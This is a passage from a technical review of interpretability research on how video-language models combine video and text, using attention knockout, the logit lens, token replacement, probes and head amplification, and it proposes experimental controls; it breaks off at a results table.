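They then stopped the last token from attending to one group of tokens at a time, in windows of nine layers. Blocking the true option in the middle-to-late layers lowered the probability of the answer. Blocking the rest of the question had little effect, and blocking the false option raised the probability.

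Kim and colleagues suggest that the task becomes easier once the false option is blocked. Renormalisation would also produce a rise, because blocking the false option increases the last token's attention to the true one, whether or not the model compared the two. The size of the rise does little to distinguish these explanations, because a probability of 0.80 can rise by at most 25 percent but can fall by 100 percent.

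The researchers conclude that the model finishes combining video and language at the option tokens, which they describe as containing temporal keywords. That description doesn't fit the counting task, whose options are the digits 0 to 3. If the conclusion holds there, it applies to options in general, not only to words about time.

### Two routes into the true option

Kim and colleagues traced how video information reaches the true option by separately blocking three connections: from the video to the true option, from the video to the non-option question, and from the non-option question to the true option. In the tasks on opposite actions, action sequence and scene change, the information mostly went straight from the video to the true option. In the tasks on moving direction and object count, information about the relevant object went first to the non-option question and then to the true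 option.

The wording of the questions probably explains the difference. "Which direction does the gray cube move in the video?" names an object that doesn't appear in options such as "Down and to the right". The model can locate the gray cube in the frames when it processes the word "cube", before it reaches any option. "What is the action being performed in the video?" doesn't name a specific action, so the model has one to check against the frames only once it reaches an option such as "Wear jacket".

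The evidence for the indirect route is weaker, because blocking its second half, from the question tokens to the option tokens, also cuts the option tokens off from the question's wording. The tokens of "Down and to the right" have to get the words "gray cube" from the question, so blocking that connection could lower the probability even if the question tokens held no information from the video.

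Researchers could separate the two by first running the prompt with the non-option question tokens blocked from attending to the video, and saving those tokens' keys and values. In a second, otherwise normal run, the option tokens would attend to the saved keys and values in place of the question's new ones. They would still receive the words "gray cube", but no video information from the question. Any fall in the probability would then measure the effect of removing that information.

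### Why copying could explain the last step

The true option already contains the first token of the answer, whether the model replies "Wear" or "A". A model could work out the answer elsewhere and then copy that token from the list. Blocking the last token from attending to the true option would disrupt the copying and lower the answer's probability, even if the option tokens held no information from the video.

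The model's wrong answers fit this explanation, since the last step seems to work the same way for whichever option the model has chosen.

The other knockouts do narrow down where the choice could be made. The non-option question comes before the options, so it can't contain a choice between them. It could hold a description of the action for the last token to compare with the options, but blocking the last token from the non-option question had little effect, as did blocking it from the video. That leaves the options and any tokens between them and the last token, such as a line break or the word "Answer".

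Each test blocks only one connection, though, so the non-option part of the question and the video could still compensate for each other. Blocking both connections at once would test for this.

### How text models choose an option

Studies of text models support the idea of a separate copying step. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla on four-option exam questions. The 70-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 68 percent of the time. The 7-billion version did so 26 percent of the time, close to chance, but reached 32 percent when the researchers scored the wording of the options instead of the letters. The smaller model evidently had some of the knowledge but couldn't turn it into a letter.

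In the large model, the researchers found 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, that account for 80 percent of the direct effect in favor of the right letter. Some of these heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the last token to the letter of the right option and raise its probability. They attend little to the option's wording. Other heads, which the researchers call "content gatherers", attend from the last token to the wording of the right answer and help the correct letter heads find the matching letter. The clearest content gatherer is in layer 24 of 80, and the correct letter head with the largest direct effect is in layer 40.

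Lieberum and colleagues stress that this account is partial. When the options were labeled A to D, a simplified version of the correct-letter heads worked as well as the full heads, but with random letters it recovered only a third to a half of the loss.

The distinction between letter and wording matters for the video results because the causal mask prevents the letter "A" from attending to "Wear jacket", which comes after it. The letter therefore can't encode whether its own option matches the video, though the letter "B" can encode something about the first option. If the model replies with a letter, the connection from that letter to the last token largely copies the letter, and any evidence that the option matches the video has to come from its wording. Kim and colleagues treated the letter as part of the true option and blocked both together.

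In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which the last token's state comes to encode the answer letter. They patched that state between two versions of a question that had the right answer in different positions. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, a text model with 32 layers, a single attention head in layer 24 determined which letter the model output.

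Layer 24 was decisive both for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and for a task that only requires copying. In the copying task, the prompt reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and the model has to give the letter next to "yellow". The layer at which the letter arrives therefore doesn't show how the model found the answer. Layer 24 is also within layers 16–25, where the last token of LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT depends on the question. The two models belong to different families, so the match is only suggestive, but a simple copying step could produce a drop in that range.

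Text models also seem to evaluate the options before they need a letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* draws this conclusion from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states as they answered school science questions. In the middle layers, the classifiers could read the position of the winning option at the line break after the last option. They could read the letter only later, near the point where the model answers. When the researchers reassigned the letters but kept the option texts in the same order, the classifiers at the line break still tracked the winning text but no longer tracked the letter.

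A model may not use all the information that a classifier can read from its state. Changing only the part of the state that the winner classifier reads had a negligible effect at the line break and a strong one at the last token. But replacing the whole state at the line breaks after individual options affected the answer. When two options swapped contents and the states moved with the wording, the replacement recovered about 70 percent of the difference in the answer's score in both models.

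This makes it plausible that the option tokens of a video model also hold an evaluation of each option. It also raises a problem for the three-way split of the prompt. If the line break after the last option is grouped with that option, the group includes a position that may hold the outcome for the whole list. Blocking the true option would then have a larger effect when it comes last. Separate curves for questions with the true option first and last would show whether this happens.

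### Evidence that copying doesn't explain

In the jacket task, stopping the true option from attending to the video in the early-to-middle layers lowered the probability of the answer. This is better evidence for Kim and colleagues' account than the effect of the last step, because the model could copy "Wear" from an option that had no access to the video.

The block might still have made the option harder to copy by leaving its tokens in an unfamiliar state. Blocking the false option, "Take off jacket", from the video instead would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the block only makes an option harder to copy, "Take off jacket" should become less probable and "Wear jacket" more probable. If the option tokens hold evidence from the video, the block would remove the evidence against "Take off jacket", and "Wear jacket" should become less probable.

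In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues gave LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters, a video with two descriptions in Italian, one correct and one minimally altered. They scored each description as the model's reply by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. This is a useful check because both descriptions were in the prompt, so a general tendency to copy can't explain why a model scores the correct one higher.

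The researchers then blocked different parts of the text from attending to the video in all layers. The table gives accuracy in percent and the changes in percentage points. Chance is 50 percent.

| Model and question type | Text only | With video | Instruction blocked | Option A blocked | Option B blocked | Instruction and both options blocked | Reply blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, spatial | 54 | 67 | +0.1 | −5.0 | −2.6 | −11.8 | −0.4 |
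| Qwen2.5-VL, causal | 62 | 81 | −0.8 | −7.9 | −4.9 | −15.5 | +0.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | 55 | 68 | −0.6 | −7.9 | −6.5 | −10.6 | −1.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, causal | 66 | 81 | −0.3 | −8.8 | −8.5 | −12.6 | +0.2 |

Blocking the instruction and both options from attending to the video removed roughly 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy that the video added. Blocking only the instruction changed very little, so most of this information must enter at the options. The reply could still attend to the video, but this evidently didn't make up for the loss.

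In Qwen2.5-VL, blocking both options and the instruction together caused a larger loss than the separate losses combined. If one option clearly matches the video, the model may be able to answer without using the other, so the loss from blocking a single option understates how much the model relies on the options as a whole.

The net changes in accuracy also understate how many answers changed, because some went from wrong to right. For Qwen2.5-VL on spatial questions, the combined block changed 26.4 percent of the choices but lowered accuracy by only 11.8 points. About 19 percent of all choices went from right to wrong and 7 percent from wrong to right. If the test had included only questions the model originally answered correctly, the same block would have lowered accuracy by about 28 points.

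The study did not test the indirect route, because its "question" was only the instruction "Choose the correct description", which mentions nothing in the video. It also didn't block the options from the reply, so it provides no evidence about the last step. The table leaves out the temporal questions, where the results were less regular.

A finer test blocked particular kinds of words within the options from accessing the video and measured how much the probability of a description dropped. Blocking nouns consistently had one of the largest effects. In LLaVA-OneVision, the largest drops often came from blocking the words that distinguish the two descriptions. Verbs mattered more for temporal questions than for spatial or causal ones. The drops occurred for wrong descriptions as well as correct ones, so they don't translate directly into changed choices.

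The jacket question would allow a stricter version of this test because "jacket" appears in both options and so doesn't distinguish them. If the option tokens collect the deciding evidence, blocking the video from "Wear" and "Take off" should disrupt the answer much more than blocking it from "jacket".

### Option bias

A model may also pick an option because of its letter or position. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) separated these two effects by testing image-language models with the option letters in normal and reversed order. On hard questions, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose "A" nearly three times as often as expected, wherever "A" appeared in the list. The models' choices were close to balanced on easy questions.

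Moving only the right answer around the list can't show whether a model is responding to an option's letter or its position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) did this with text models and found that some avoided D. D always labelled the fourth option, so the letter or the position could have been the cause.

Video models have similar biases. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) cites 2025 measurements by Loginova and colleagues, and also reports a position bias in video models that choose among several candidate answers they have produced. *VideoJev* (2026) trains a video model to score each option, and shuffles the options during training to discourage shortcuts based on position, unless the question refers to the options by position.

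Such a bias would distort a subset limited to correctly answered questions. Suppose a model can reliably answer 40 percent of two-option questions and always picks "A" on the rest, with the right answers split evenly between "A" and "B". It gets 70 percent of the questions right, 40 percent reliably and 30 percent by luck. Among its correct answers, 71 percent are "A" and 43 percent are lucky. For the lucky answers, blocking the true option from the last token could still cause a large drop even though the video played no part, because the model would have nowhere to copy "A" from.

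Separate results for "A" and "B" would show this. If the true option mattered about equally for both letters, the bias would be a minor concern.

### Tests that would decide between the explanations

Four changes to the original experiment would help to separate copying and option bias from the use of video evidence at the options.

| Test | Result expected from copying or bias alone | Result expected if the options hold video evidence | What researchers have run |
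|---|---|---|---|
| Block the letter and the wording separately from the last token | Only the token that the model copies matters | The rest of the wording matters too | Lieberum and colleagues found separate heads for letter and wording in a text model |
| Reorder the options | A biased model keeps the same letter or position | The choice follows the wording | *From Vision to Language* randomised the letters, but didn't compare the orders |
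| Remove the video and block the chosen option from the last token | The drop is as large as with the video | The drop is smaller than with the video | Gou and colleagues and *From Vision to Language* measured accuracy without video access, but not this drop |
| Swap in option states from another video | The answer stays the same | The answer changes with the states | *When Models Decide and When They Bind* swapped option states in text models |

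The first test depends on how the model replies. If it replies in words, "Wear" is both the token to copy and part of the evidence, so blocking the wording can't show which role mattered. Asking for a letter avoids this problem. It's better to use the usual A to D, because unfamiliar letters can change how the model reaches its answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first favoured A to D and switched to the labels it was given only at layer 29.

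Gou and colleagues cut all text off from the video but treated the text as one group, so their scores don't show what happened at the options. Removing the video will make a model less confident, which complicates the comparison because a low starting probability affects the relative change. Researchers would have to compare questions on which the model is about equally confident with and without the video.

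The most direct test would be to reuse the original and reversed jacket clips, but swap the states of the option tokens between runs instead of those of the video tokens. Both runs would list the same options in the same order, so the tokens available for copying would be the same. If the answer still changed from "Wear jacket" to "Take off jacket", the option tokens' states must have held evidence about the direction of the movement.

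In LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT, layers 15 to 20 would be reasonable first choices for the swap, because the states at layer 5 would contain little video information and by layer 28 the last token would already have received information from the options. The option tokens could still attend to the original clip after the swap, so the experiment should also replace their states in all later layers, or block their attention to the video from that point on.

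### Questions without options

Kim and colleagues made open-ended versions of three tasks: opposite actions, moving direction and object count. Without answer options, the last token got much of its information directly from the video. The probability of the right answer began to rise around layer 20, as it did in the multiple-choice versions.

Without the options, video and text information combined at the last token instead. This is some of the best evidence that the options do more than supply a token to copy. If the model worked out the answer elsewhere and used the options only to look up the reply, removing them shouldn't change how the video information travels.

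However, the prompts also end differently. The multiple-choice prompt ends with a cue such as "Answer:", while the open-ended one stops mid-sentence, as in "The gray cube moves to the". The final "the" may attend to the video simply because the next word has to be a direction. Researchers could check this by keeping the options and adding the unfinished sentence after them. If the last token still took little information directly from the video, the options would be the likely reason.

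### Longer answers

To study answers of more than one word, Kim and colleagues used the temporal questions in VCGBench, a benchmark of conversations about videos. They used a language tool to find the verbs in the model's replies and measured the probability of each verb just before the model produced it. For "A boy swings a bat and runs to the bases", they gave the model "A boy" and tracked "swings", then gave it "A boy swings a bat and" and tracked "runs".

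For the first verb, the model relied more on video information that passed through the question. As the number of earlier verbs grew from one to three, blocking the last token from attending to the reply so far hurt the model's predictions more, while blocking it from attending to the question or the video hurt them less. Blocking the earlier part of the reply from attending to the video also had a larger effect. The researchers conclude that the verbs already produced become new places where the model combines video and text information.

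Ordinary language prediction may explain part of the shift. After "A boy swings a bat and", a text model could guess "runs" without seeing the clip, so the reply would matter more even if it carried no video information. Language prediction doesn't as easily explain why blocking the reply from the video has a growing effect.

The role of verbs remains uncertain because the experiments blocked the whole earlier reply. "Boy" and "bat" could have carried the information just as well, and nouns were often the more important words in the options that *From Vision to Language* tested. Blocking equal numbers of verb and noun tokens separately would show whether verbs have a special role.

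## Decoding what video tokens and the last token hold at each layer

Attention knockout can show that the answer needs something that passes from the frames to "Wear jacket" in the middle layers, but not what that something is. The usual tool for finding out is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020. It treats a state from the middle of the model as if it were the final one:

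1. Run the model on the prompt and save the vector $x_i^{(\ell)}$ at position $i$ after layer $\ell$.
2. Multiply it by the output matrix $W_U$, which the model itself uses only after the final layer.
3. Apply a softmax, then read off the most probable word or the probability of a chosen word.

$$P_i^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,x_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Models usually normalise the final state before this multiplication, but the formula Zhang and colleagues give omits that step. Normalisation can change which word ranks first, so it's worth checking whether both studies applied it before comparing their curves.

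Suppose the vocabulary contains only "jacket", "wear" and "the", and their rows in $W_U$ are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). At layer 5, a video token has the state (0.5, 0.5). Every word gets a score of 1, so each has a probability of one third. By layer 20, the state is (1.5, 0.2) and the scores are 3.0, 0.4 and 1.7, which gives "jacket" a probability of 74 percent.

If each state had a third number, and all three rows had a zero in that place, the number could be 3 when the person is putting the jacket on and −3 when they are taking it off without changing any word's probability. An attention head could still use this number, because heads have their own matrices. Real output matrices have more rows than columns, so hardly any direction is completely invisible to the lens. But a direction can matter a lot to some head and barely affect which word comes first. So if the lens shows no word for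 an object, the state may still contain the information in another form.

The logit lens also suits the last token better than it suits video tokens. At the last token, the final layer's result is the model's actual prediction. Training usually scores only the text of the reply, so a video token doesn't have to produce a word. When it does, the word may be the next one rather than the one in view. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the logit lens returns "potato" for an image token that covers the printed word "couch".

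### Object words and action words in the video tokens

Kim and colleagues applied the lens to the video tokens of LLaVA-NeXT-13B-Video-FT, the larger version of their main model, on videos from the action-sequence task. They collected 19 spatial words (such as "bag", "door" and "person") and 13 temporal words (such as "put", "sit" and "throw") from the task's questions. They counted how often a word from each group ranked first at any video token. Spatial words appeared in very early layers, and temporal words appeared from the middle layers on.

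That order fits the knockout results, since frames have to exchange information before a token can represent a movement. But the word lists make this evidence weaker than it seems. They count "sitting", "holding" and "open" as temporal, though a single frame can show that someone is sitting or holding a cup, or that a door is open. They also count "on", "up" and "down". A simple check would be to show the model the same frame eight times. If the temporal words still appeared in the middle layers, they would reflect posture rather than a comparison between frames.

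The early spatial words need a baseline too. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a person throws a piece of clothing, and most of the listed image tokens decode in the first five layers as fragments such as "yter" and "kwiet", but one decodes as "wheel" and another as "middle". If real words turn up by accident, some of Kim and colleagues' 19 words will too, and their list includes "blank", which is probably the first piece of "blanket". Counting the same words on videos that don't contain the objects would show how many early hits to expect by accident.

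Kim and colleagues also mapped where the words appeared. Spatial words appeared early on the tokens of prominent objects, and temporal words appeared later, mainly on the remaining tokens. The researchers suggest that the model prioritizes locating objects. Part of this pattern may come from counting only the top word for each token. A token that decodes as "table" can't also count as "sit", even if "sit" is a close second.

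### When the true option takes the lead

Kim and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the true and false options at the last token across layers. The true option's probability rose abruptly from about layer 20, without a long phase of competition between the options. The transfer of video information to the question ends at about the same depth, and Kim and colleagues conclude that a correct decision depends on that transfer succeeding.

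The softmax accounts for some of the abruptness. An option's first token competes with the whole vocabulary, which might have 32,000 entries. If all the others have a score of 0, and the option's score starts at 0 at layer 10 and grows by 1 per layer, its probability is 1 percent at layer 16, 9 percent at layer 18, 41 percent at layer 20 and 84 percent at layer 22. The probability seems to jump even though the score grows at a constant rate. Plotting the difference between the two options' scores would avoid this and might reveal a preference several layers earlier.

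Using only correctly answered questions also guarantees that the true option wins in the end, so only the timing of its rise is informative. The rise at layer 20 could mean that the last token forms the choice there, or that it receives a choice the option tokens already held, since it draws on the question mostly in layers 16–25.

### Replacing the tokens that show the object

Zhang and colleagues tested where a video model keeps information about an object. They drew a box around the object in each key frame and took the video tokens whose patches lie fully inside it. Before the language model's first layer, they replaced these tokens with an average visual vector computed from 10,000 unrelated images, which keeps the usual scale but shows nothing in particular. The model then had to complete a sentence such as "The object is", or say whether the object appears in the video.

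One control replaced randomly chosen video tokens. The other replaced register tokens, which have unusually long vectors and may store information about the whole image. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy LLaVA-NeXT-V, a video-trained model with 7 billion parameters, lost from a starting accuracy of 100%.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Loss, open-ended | Loss, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
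| Register tokens | 13 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Random | 100 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Random | 500 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Random | 900 | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Object | 354 | 82.7 | 37.7 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 476 | 87.5 | 50.7 |
| Object and tokens up to two away | 634 | 92.6 | 55.1 |

(The running text of *CircuitProbe* pairs the 92.6-point loss with 573 tokens, a number that belongs to a different model's results.)

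The filter on the questions largely fixed the size of the object losses in advance, but not how much they differ from the losses for random tokens. That difference is large, but the random tokens are a lenient control. They are scattered over the frames, so each one usually has intact neighbours that show the same wall or sleeve, while the object's tokens form a solid block. A block of background tokens of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

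The controls caused larger losses in other models. In LLaVA-OneVision, which was trained on images, replacing 13 register tokens lowered performance on open-ended questions by 15.3 points, and replacing 100, 500 or 900 random tokens lowered it by about 15 points each time. Because the loss was about the same for 100 tokens as for 900, it can't come from the information in them. About 15 of the 59.5 points lost when the object's tokens were replaced therefore seem to come from replacing any tokens at all.

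In the video-trained model with 34 billion parameters, the controls failed on yes/no questions. Replacing 13 register tokens lowered the score by 98.2 points, more than the 88.3-point loss from replacing the object's tokens, and replacing 100 random tokens lowered it by 70.3. Zhang and colleagues describe the 34B results as closely mirroring those of the smaller models. This is true of the image-trained version on yes/no questions, where replacing the control tokens lowered the score by 3 to 4 points and replacing the object's tokens lowered it by 70 to 82. The results on open-ended questions are less clear. Replacing random tokens lowered the score by 40 to 46 points in the image-trained version and 7 to 22 in the video-trained one. The loss from replacing register tokens is identical to two decimals in both versions, so one figure may be a copying error.

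The experiment extends one in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024), which used still images and LLaVA 1.5. Replacing only the object's own tokens, 12.6 on average, removed the object from a third of the model's descriptions. Replacing the adjacent tokens as well raised this to 72 percent. The objects covered 2 to 4 percent of the image, so much of the model's information about them came from patches along their edges. Replacing register tokens had little effect in that study. Results from both studies indicate that the encoder leaves information about an object largely in the tokens at the object's position.

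### Putting the object's name in its place

Zhang and colleagues then filled the object's positions with the embedding of its name, for example "towel". Open-ended accuracy rose from 17.3 to 82.9 percent, recovering 79 percent of the accuracy lost in the earlier replacement. Using a wrong name lowered accuracy. They conclude that the model reasons with language-like representations of the object.

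The inserted word is also the answer, so a language model could repeat it without representing the object in the scene. If the question is which object the person took, for example, the prompt now contains "towel" hundreds of times. The recovery shows that the model can use a word in these positions, but not that it normally turns visual tokens into words first.

Putting "towel" at random background positions would test whether the location matters. Naming several objects, such as the towel, the laptop and the door, each at its own position, would prevent the model from answering with the only noun it was given. To pick the towel, it would have to relate the name to the person's action, as encoded in the surrounding tokens.

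### Why the words appear so late

Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens on the object's tokens. At each layer they measured the share of these tokens whose top word was the right object or action, and the average probability of that word. Both stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers and then levelled off. They take the rise to mark the layers where visual information becomes usable for the answer.

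This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that object words appear in early layers. They counted occurrences of 19 words anywhere in the video, so their count can include a few early matches while most of an object's own tokens still don't decode to the right word.

The conflict with the knockout results is more serious, because the text tokens have received most of their video information by about 60 percent of the depth. LLaVA-OneVision appears in both lines of work, and its accuracy barely changed when Gou and colleagues deleted its video tokens after layer 18 of 28. Those answers can hardly depend on words that first appear in the video tokens after that layer. Part of the conflict may come from the vague label "middle-to-late", since a rise that starts at half depth would still overlap with the transfer of video information to the text. Running the lens and the cutoff test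 on the same questions would show how much the two overlap.

If the overlap is small, the text tokens must take in visual information in a form that the output matrix doesn't turn into the right word. Krojer and colleagues provide good evidence that such a form exists. They ran a text model on nearly 3 million image captions, stored the caption words' states at eight layers, and searched these for the states most similar to each image token. For example, a token on a clock tower might match the state of "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". They used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five best matches fitted the image, and its judgments agreed substantially with those of human judges on a sample.

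By this measure, an average of 68 percent of image tokens across 15 models and all tested layers had a fitting description, compared with 24 percent for the logit lens. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues built, the logit lens found a fitting word for under 25 percent of tokens in the lower layers, while their method mostly found one for 60 to 85 percent at every layer, including the input. Image tokens at the input most resembled text states from the middle of the model, often layers 8 to 16. The logit lens compares them with the output vocabulary instead, which would explain why it returns fragments. The tuned lens, a refinement that learns a correction for each layer, didn't help.

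The gap between the two methods may come partly from the words they can return. Every word in the collection comes from an image caption, so even a poor match has a fair chance of fitting a picture, whereas the logit lens can return any fragment in the vocabulary. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the captions may influence the judgments. The share was much lower, 33 to 35 percent, in LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They studied still images and didn't test whether these representations affect the model's answers.

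*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing the states of image tokens affects answers, using five tasks posed once as an image and once as text. Counting, for example, used either a picture of objects or a list of their names. The image tokens came to resemble the matching text only in late layers, after their information had moved to later positions. When the researchers copied these late states back into earlier layers, accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about a third of the gap to the text versions.

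The reported gain comes from the best of several hundred combinations of layers, which inflates it somewhat. But the same procedure on the text prompts helped less in about 79 percent of cases, so neither the search nor the extra computation is likely to explain all of the gain. In normal use, the text positions evidently work with less word-like states and perform slightly worse as a result.

This study's finding that image and text states align in late layers and *LatentLens*'s finding that image tokens are readable in early layers can both be right. Nikankin and colleagues compared image and text states at the same layer, while Krojer and colleagues also searched text states from other layers. If an image token at layer 2 resembles a text state from layer 10, only the search across layers finds the match.

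Zhang and colleagues' own knockout experiment hints at the same thing for video. They stopped the last token from attending to the object's tokens in one of five stretches of layers at a time. In LLaVA-NeXT-V, accuracy fell by 25 points for the earliest stretch, 30 for the second-to-last and 27 for the last. They emphasise the slightly larger drops in later layers, but accuracy also fell when they blocked the early layers, where the lens shows almost nothing. Blocking all the layers together lowered accuracy by only 32 points, hardly more than blocking a single stretch. About a quarter of the answers may be fragile enough to change under any such disruption, and blocking an equal number of random video tokens would test this.

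### What trained classifiers find

Probes are simple classifiers that predict a property of the video directly from saved states, without using the output vocabulary. Three studies from 2026 have used them on video language models. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* uses probes to predict each frame's place in the sequence in Qwen3-VL-4B. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* probes for the direction of time. *ORDO*, which introduces a training method based on frame order, probes Qwen3.5-9B for whether something in the clip speeds up or slows down.

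| Study | Position | Earlier layers | Later layers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* | Video tokens | 27% entering layer 3 | 84% by layer 20 | 10% |
| *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* | A token that can draw on all frames | 66–68% | 51–53% | about 50% |
| *ORDO* | Last token | 83% at layer 4 | 60% at the final layer | about 50% |

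The *ORDO* result is the most relevant to the conflict in timing. A text position already carries information about the motion at layer 4, long before we would expect the logit lens to show an answer. The sample is small, with 164 clips and a standard error of about 3 points, and a probe can use any feature that happens to differ between the two kinds of clip. But the result fits the view that text positions receive visual information early, in a form that isn't yet words.

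The same model chose correctly between "speeding up" and "slowing down" only 52 percent of the time, even though its video tokens contained the information it needed. After the new training its choices were 90 percent correct, while the probe's accuracy on the video tokens rose only from 84 to 87 percent, so most of the improvement came from getting existing information through to the answer. The stress-test study found a similar loss with depth, with linear probe accuracy falling from 73.1 percent in the vision encoder to 53.0 percent in a late layer of the language model. It interprets this as the language model discarding the direction of time, but acknowledges that the information might survive in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

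Successfully decoding frame order doesn't show that a model tracks how an event unfolds. When the researchers shuffled the frames, their probe still identified each frame's position in the input 80 percent of the time, but its position in the original clip only 1 percent of the time. The probe had learned to recognise positions in the input, not the stage of the event that a frame shows. A model could therefore encode perfectly which frame came fifth without representing whether the jacket is being put on or taken off.

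Sparse autoencoders might eventually give a more detailed view. They express a state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, so researchers don't have to choose which property to look for in advance. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to vision encoders. Standard sparse autoencoders found interpretable features, such as objects and parts of scenes, but did not track them consistently from frame to frame. There seems to be no comparable work yet on the language model inside a video language model.

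Researchers could settle the timing more directly by removing the word-like part of the states and checking whether the model still answers correctly. For a question about a towel, they could take the object's tokens at every layer up to the cutoff and subtract the component along the row for "towel" in the output matrix. As a control, they could subtract the component for an unrelated word. If the model still answered "towel" without the "towel" component, the text tokens would be relying on something that the logit lens doesn't measure. If accuracy collapsed only when that component was removed, even a faint trace of the word in the early layers would matter, and the low curves in *CircuitProbe* would understate its importance.

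## Reading attention maps and changing individual heads

An attention map shows how much weight a token gives to each patch of each frame. A head's output also depends on the value vectors at the positions it attends to, so the map alone doesn't show what the model used. Suppose the word "Wear" gives 0.9 of its attention to a sleeve in frame 3 and 0.1 to the same sleeve in frame 4, and the two video tokens have the same value vector. Swapping the weights would change the map but not the head's output.

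In 2019, researchers who work on text debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, and very different weights could often give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had fitted these alternative weights to one example at a time, with the rest of the model fixed, which doesn't show that training could have produced them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, the new weights were less useful than the originals in a simpler diagnostic model.

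Both sides were partly right. More than one attention map may be compatible with the same answer, but learned attention weights can still carry information about the input. To find out whether an answer depends on a particular attention pattern, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the answer changes.

### Maps for words about time

In Kim and colleagues' attention maps, the words "begins" and "ends" attended to the matching moments of the clip. When the researchers blocked attention between frames, the words' attention shifted to the nearest video tokens. The maps do not show whether the model's answer depends on where "begins" attends.

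The map for "ends" is also weaker evidence than the one for "begins". The last frames are nearest to the question, so a word that favored nearby tokens regardless of their content would also attend to the end of the clip. "Begins" has to attend to distant tokens to find the right moment.

Kim and colleagues show more maps for "down", "first", "from" and "left", from other TVBench tasks. In the intact model, these words attend to frames around the change of action, the change of scene or the object's movement. With the exchange blocked, the maps look much the same from frame to frame. This failure differs from a drift towards the nearest tokens, and a few selected maps can't show which of the two is typical.

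A simple measure would replace the pictures. For each clip, researchers could ask one question with "begins" and an otherwise identical one with "ends", and compute

$$D = a_{\text{begins}}-a_{\text{ends}}$$

where each $a$ is the share of the word's video attention that falls on the first half of the frames. The two words sit at the same place in the prompt, so attention by position alone gives a $D$ of about zero. An average over all clips, with and without the block, would show how common the pattern is.

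### How CircuitProbe picks temporal heads

In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang and colleagues use attention patterns to choose which heads to change. They use three measures to look for "temporal" heads, which they expect to combine evidence from different moments.

The first is the share of a head's attention that goes to video tokens instead of text. The other two describe how the head divides its video attention among the frames. If $p_t$ is the share that goes to frame $t$, the effective number of frames is

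$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_t p_t^2}$$

For a head that attends to a single frame, the sum and $n_{\text{eff}}$ are both 1. For a head that divides its attention evenly among four frames, the sum is $4\times 0.25^2=0.25$, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 4. A head that puts 70 percent of its attention on one frame and 10 percent on each of three others has an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of only 1.9, although it also attends to four frames.

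The third measure is the standard deviation of the attention over time, with the first frame at 0 and the last at 1. It separates a head that covers four neighbouring frames from one that covers the whole clip:

| Attention over 16 frames | Effective number of frames | Spread over time |
|---|---|---|
| All on one frame | 1 | 0 |
| Evenly on four neighbouring frames | 4 | 0.07 |
| Evenly on frames 1, 6, 11 and 16 | 4 | 0.37 |
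| Evenly on all 16 frames | 16 | 0.31 |
| Half on the first frame, half on the last | 2 | 0.50 |

A head has to pass all three of Zhang and colleagues' thresholds, which are 0.1 for the share on video, 2.0 for the effective number of frames and 0.8 for the spread. But the spread can't exceed 0.5, the value in the last row, so no head could pass the test as published. They mention a calibration based on percentiles, and 0.8 may be a percentile rank listed as a raw value. They also list a fourth threshold, 0.6, which the selection rule doesn't use. Anyone repeating the experiment would need their list of heads or their code.

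Even with the right threshold, these measures capture how widely a head spreads its attention across frames, not whether it uses temporal information. If a head attends to the same content when the clip runs backwards, its effective number of frames and its spread stay the same. A head that averages all frames equally, whatever they show, scores well on both measures, while a head that attends mostly to one moment, as in the map for "begins", would fail.

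### What amplification did to the scores

Zhang and colleagues then multiplied the output of the selected heads by a factor $\lambda$, in one window of layers at a time, without retraining. The attention weights stay the same, but each head adds a larger vector to the residual stream. They tested this on TempCompass with 16 and 32 frames, using Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of LLaVA-OneVision, one trained on video and one only on images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

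| Layers amplified | Qwen2.5-VL, 16 frames | Qwen2.5-VL, 32 frames | OneVision (video), 16 | OneVision (video), 32 | OneVision (image), 16 | OneVision (image), 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 74.6 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
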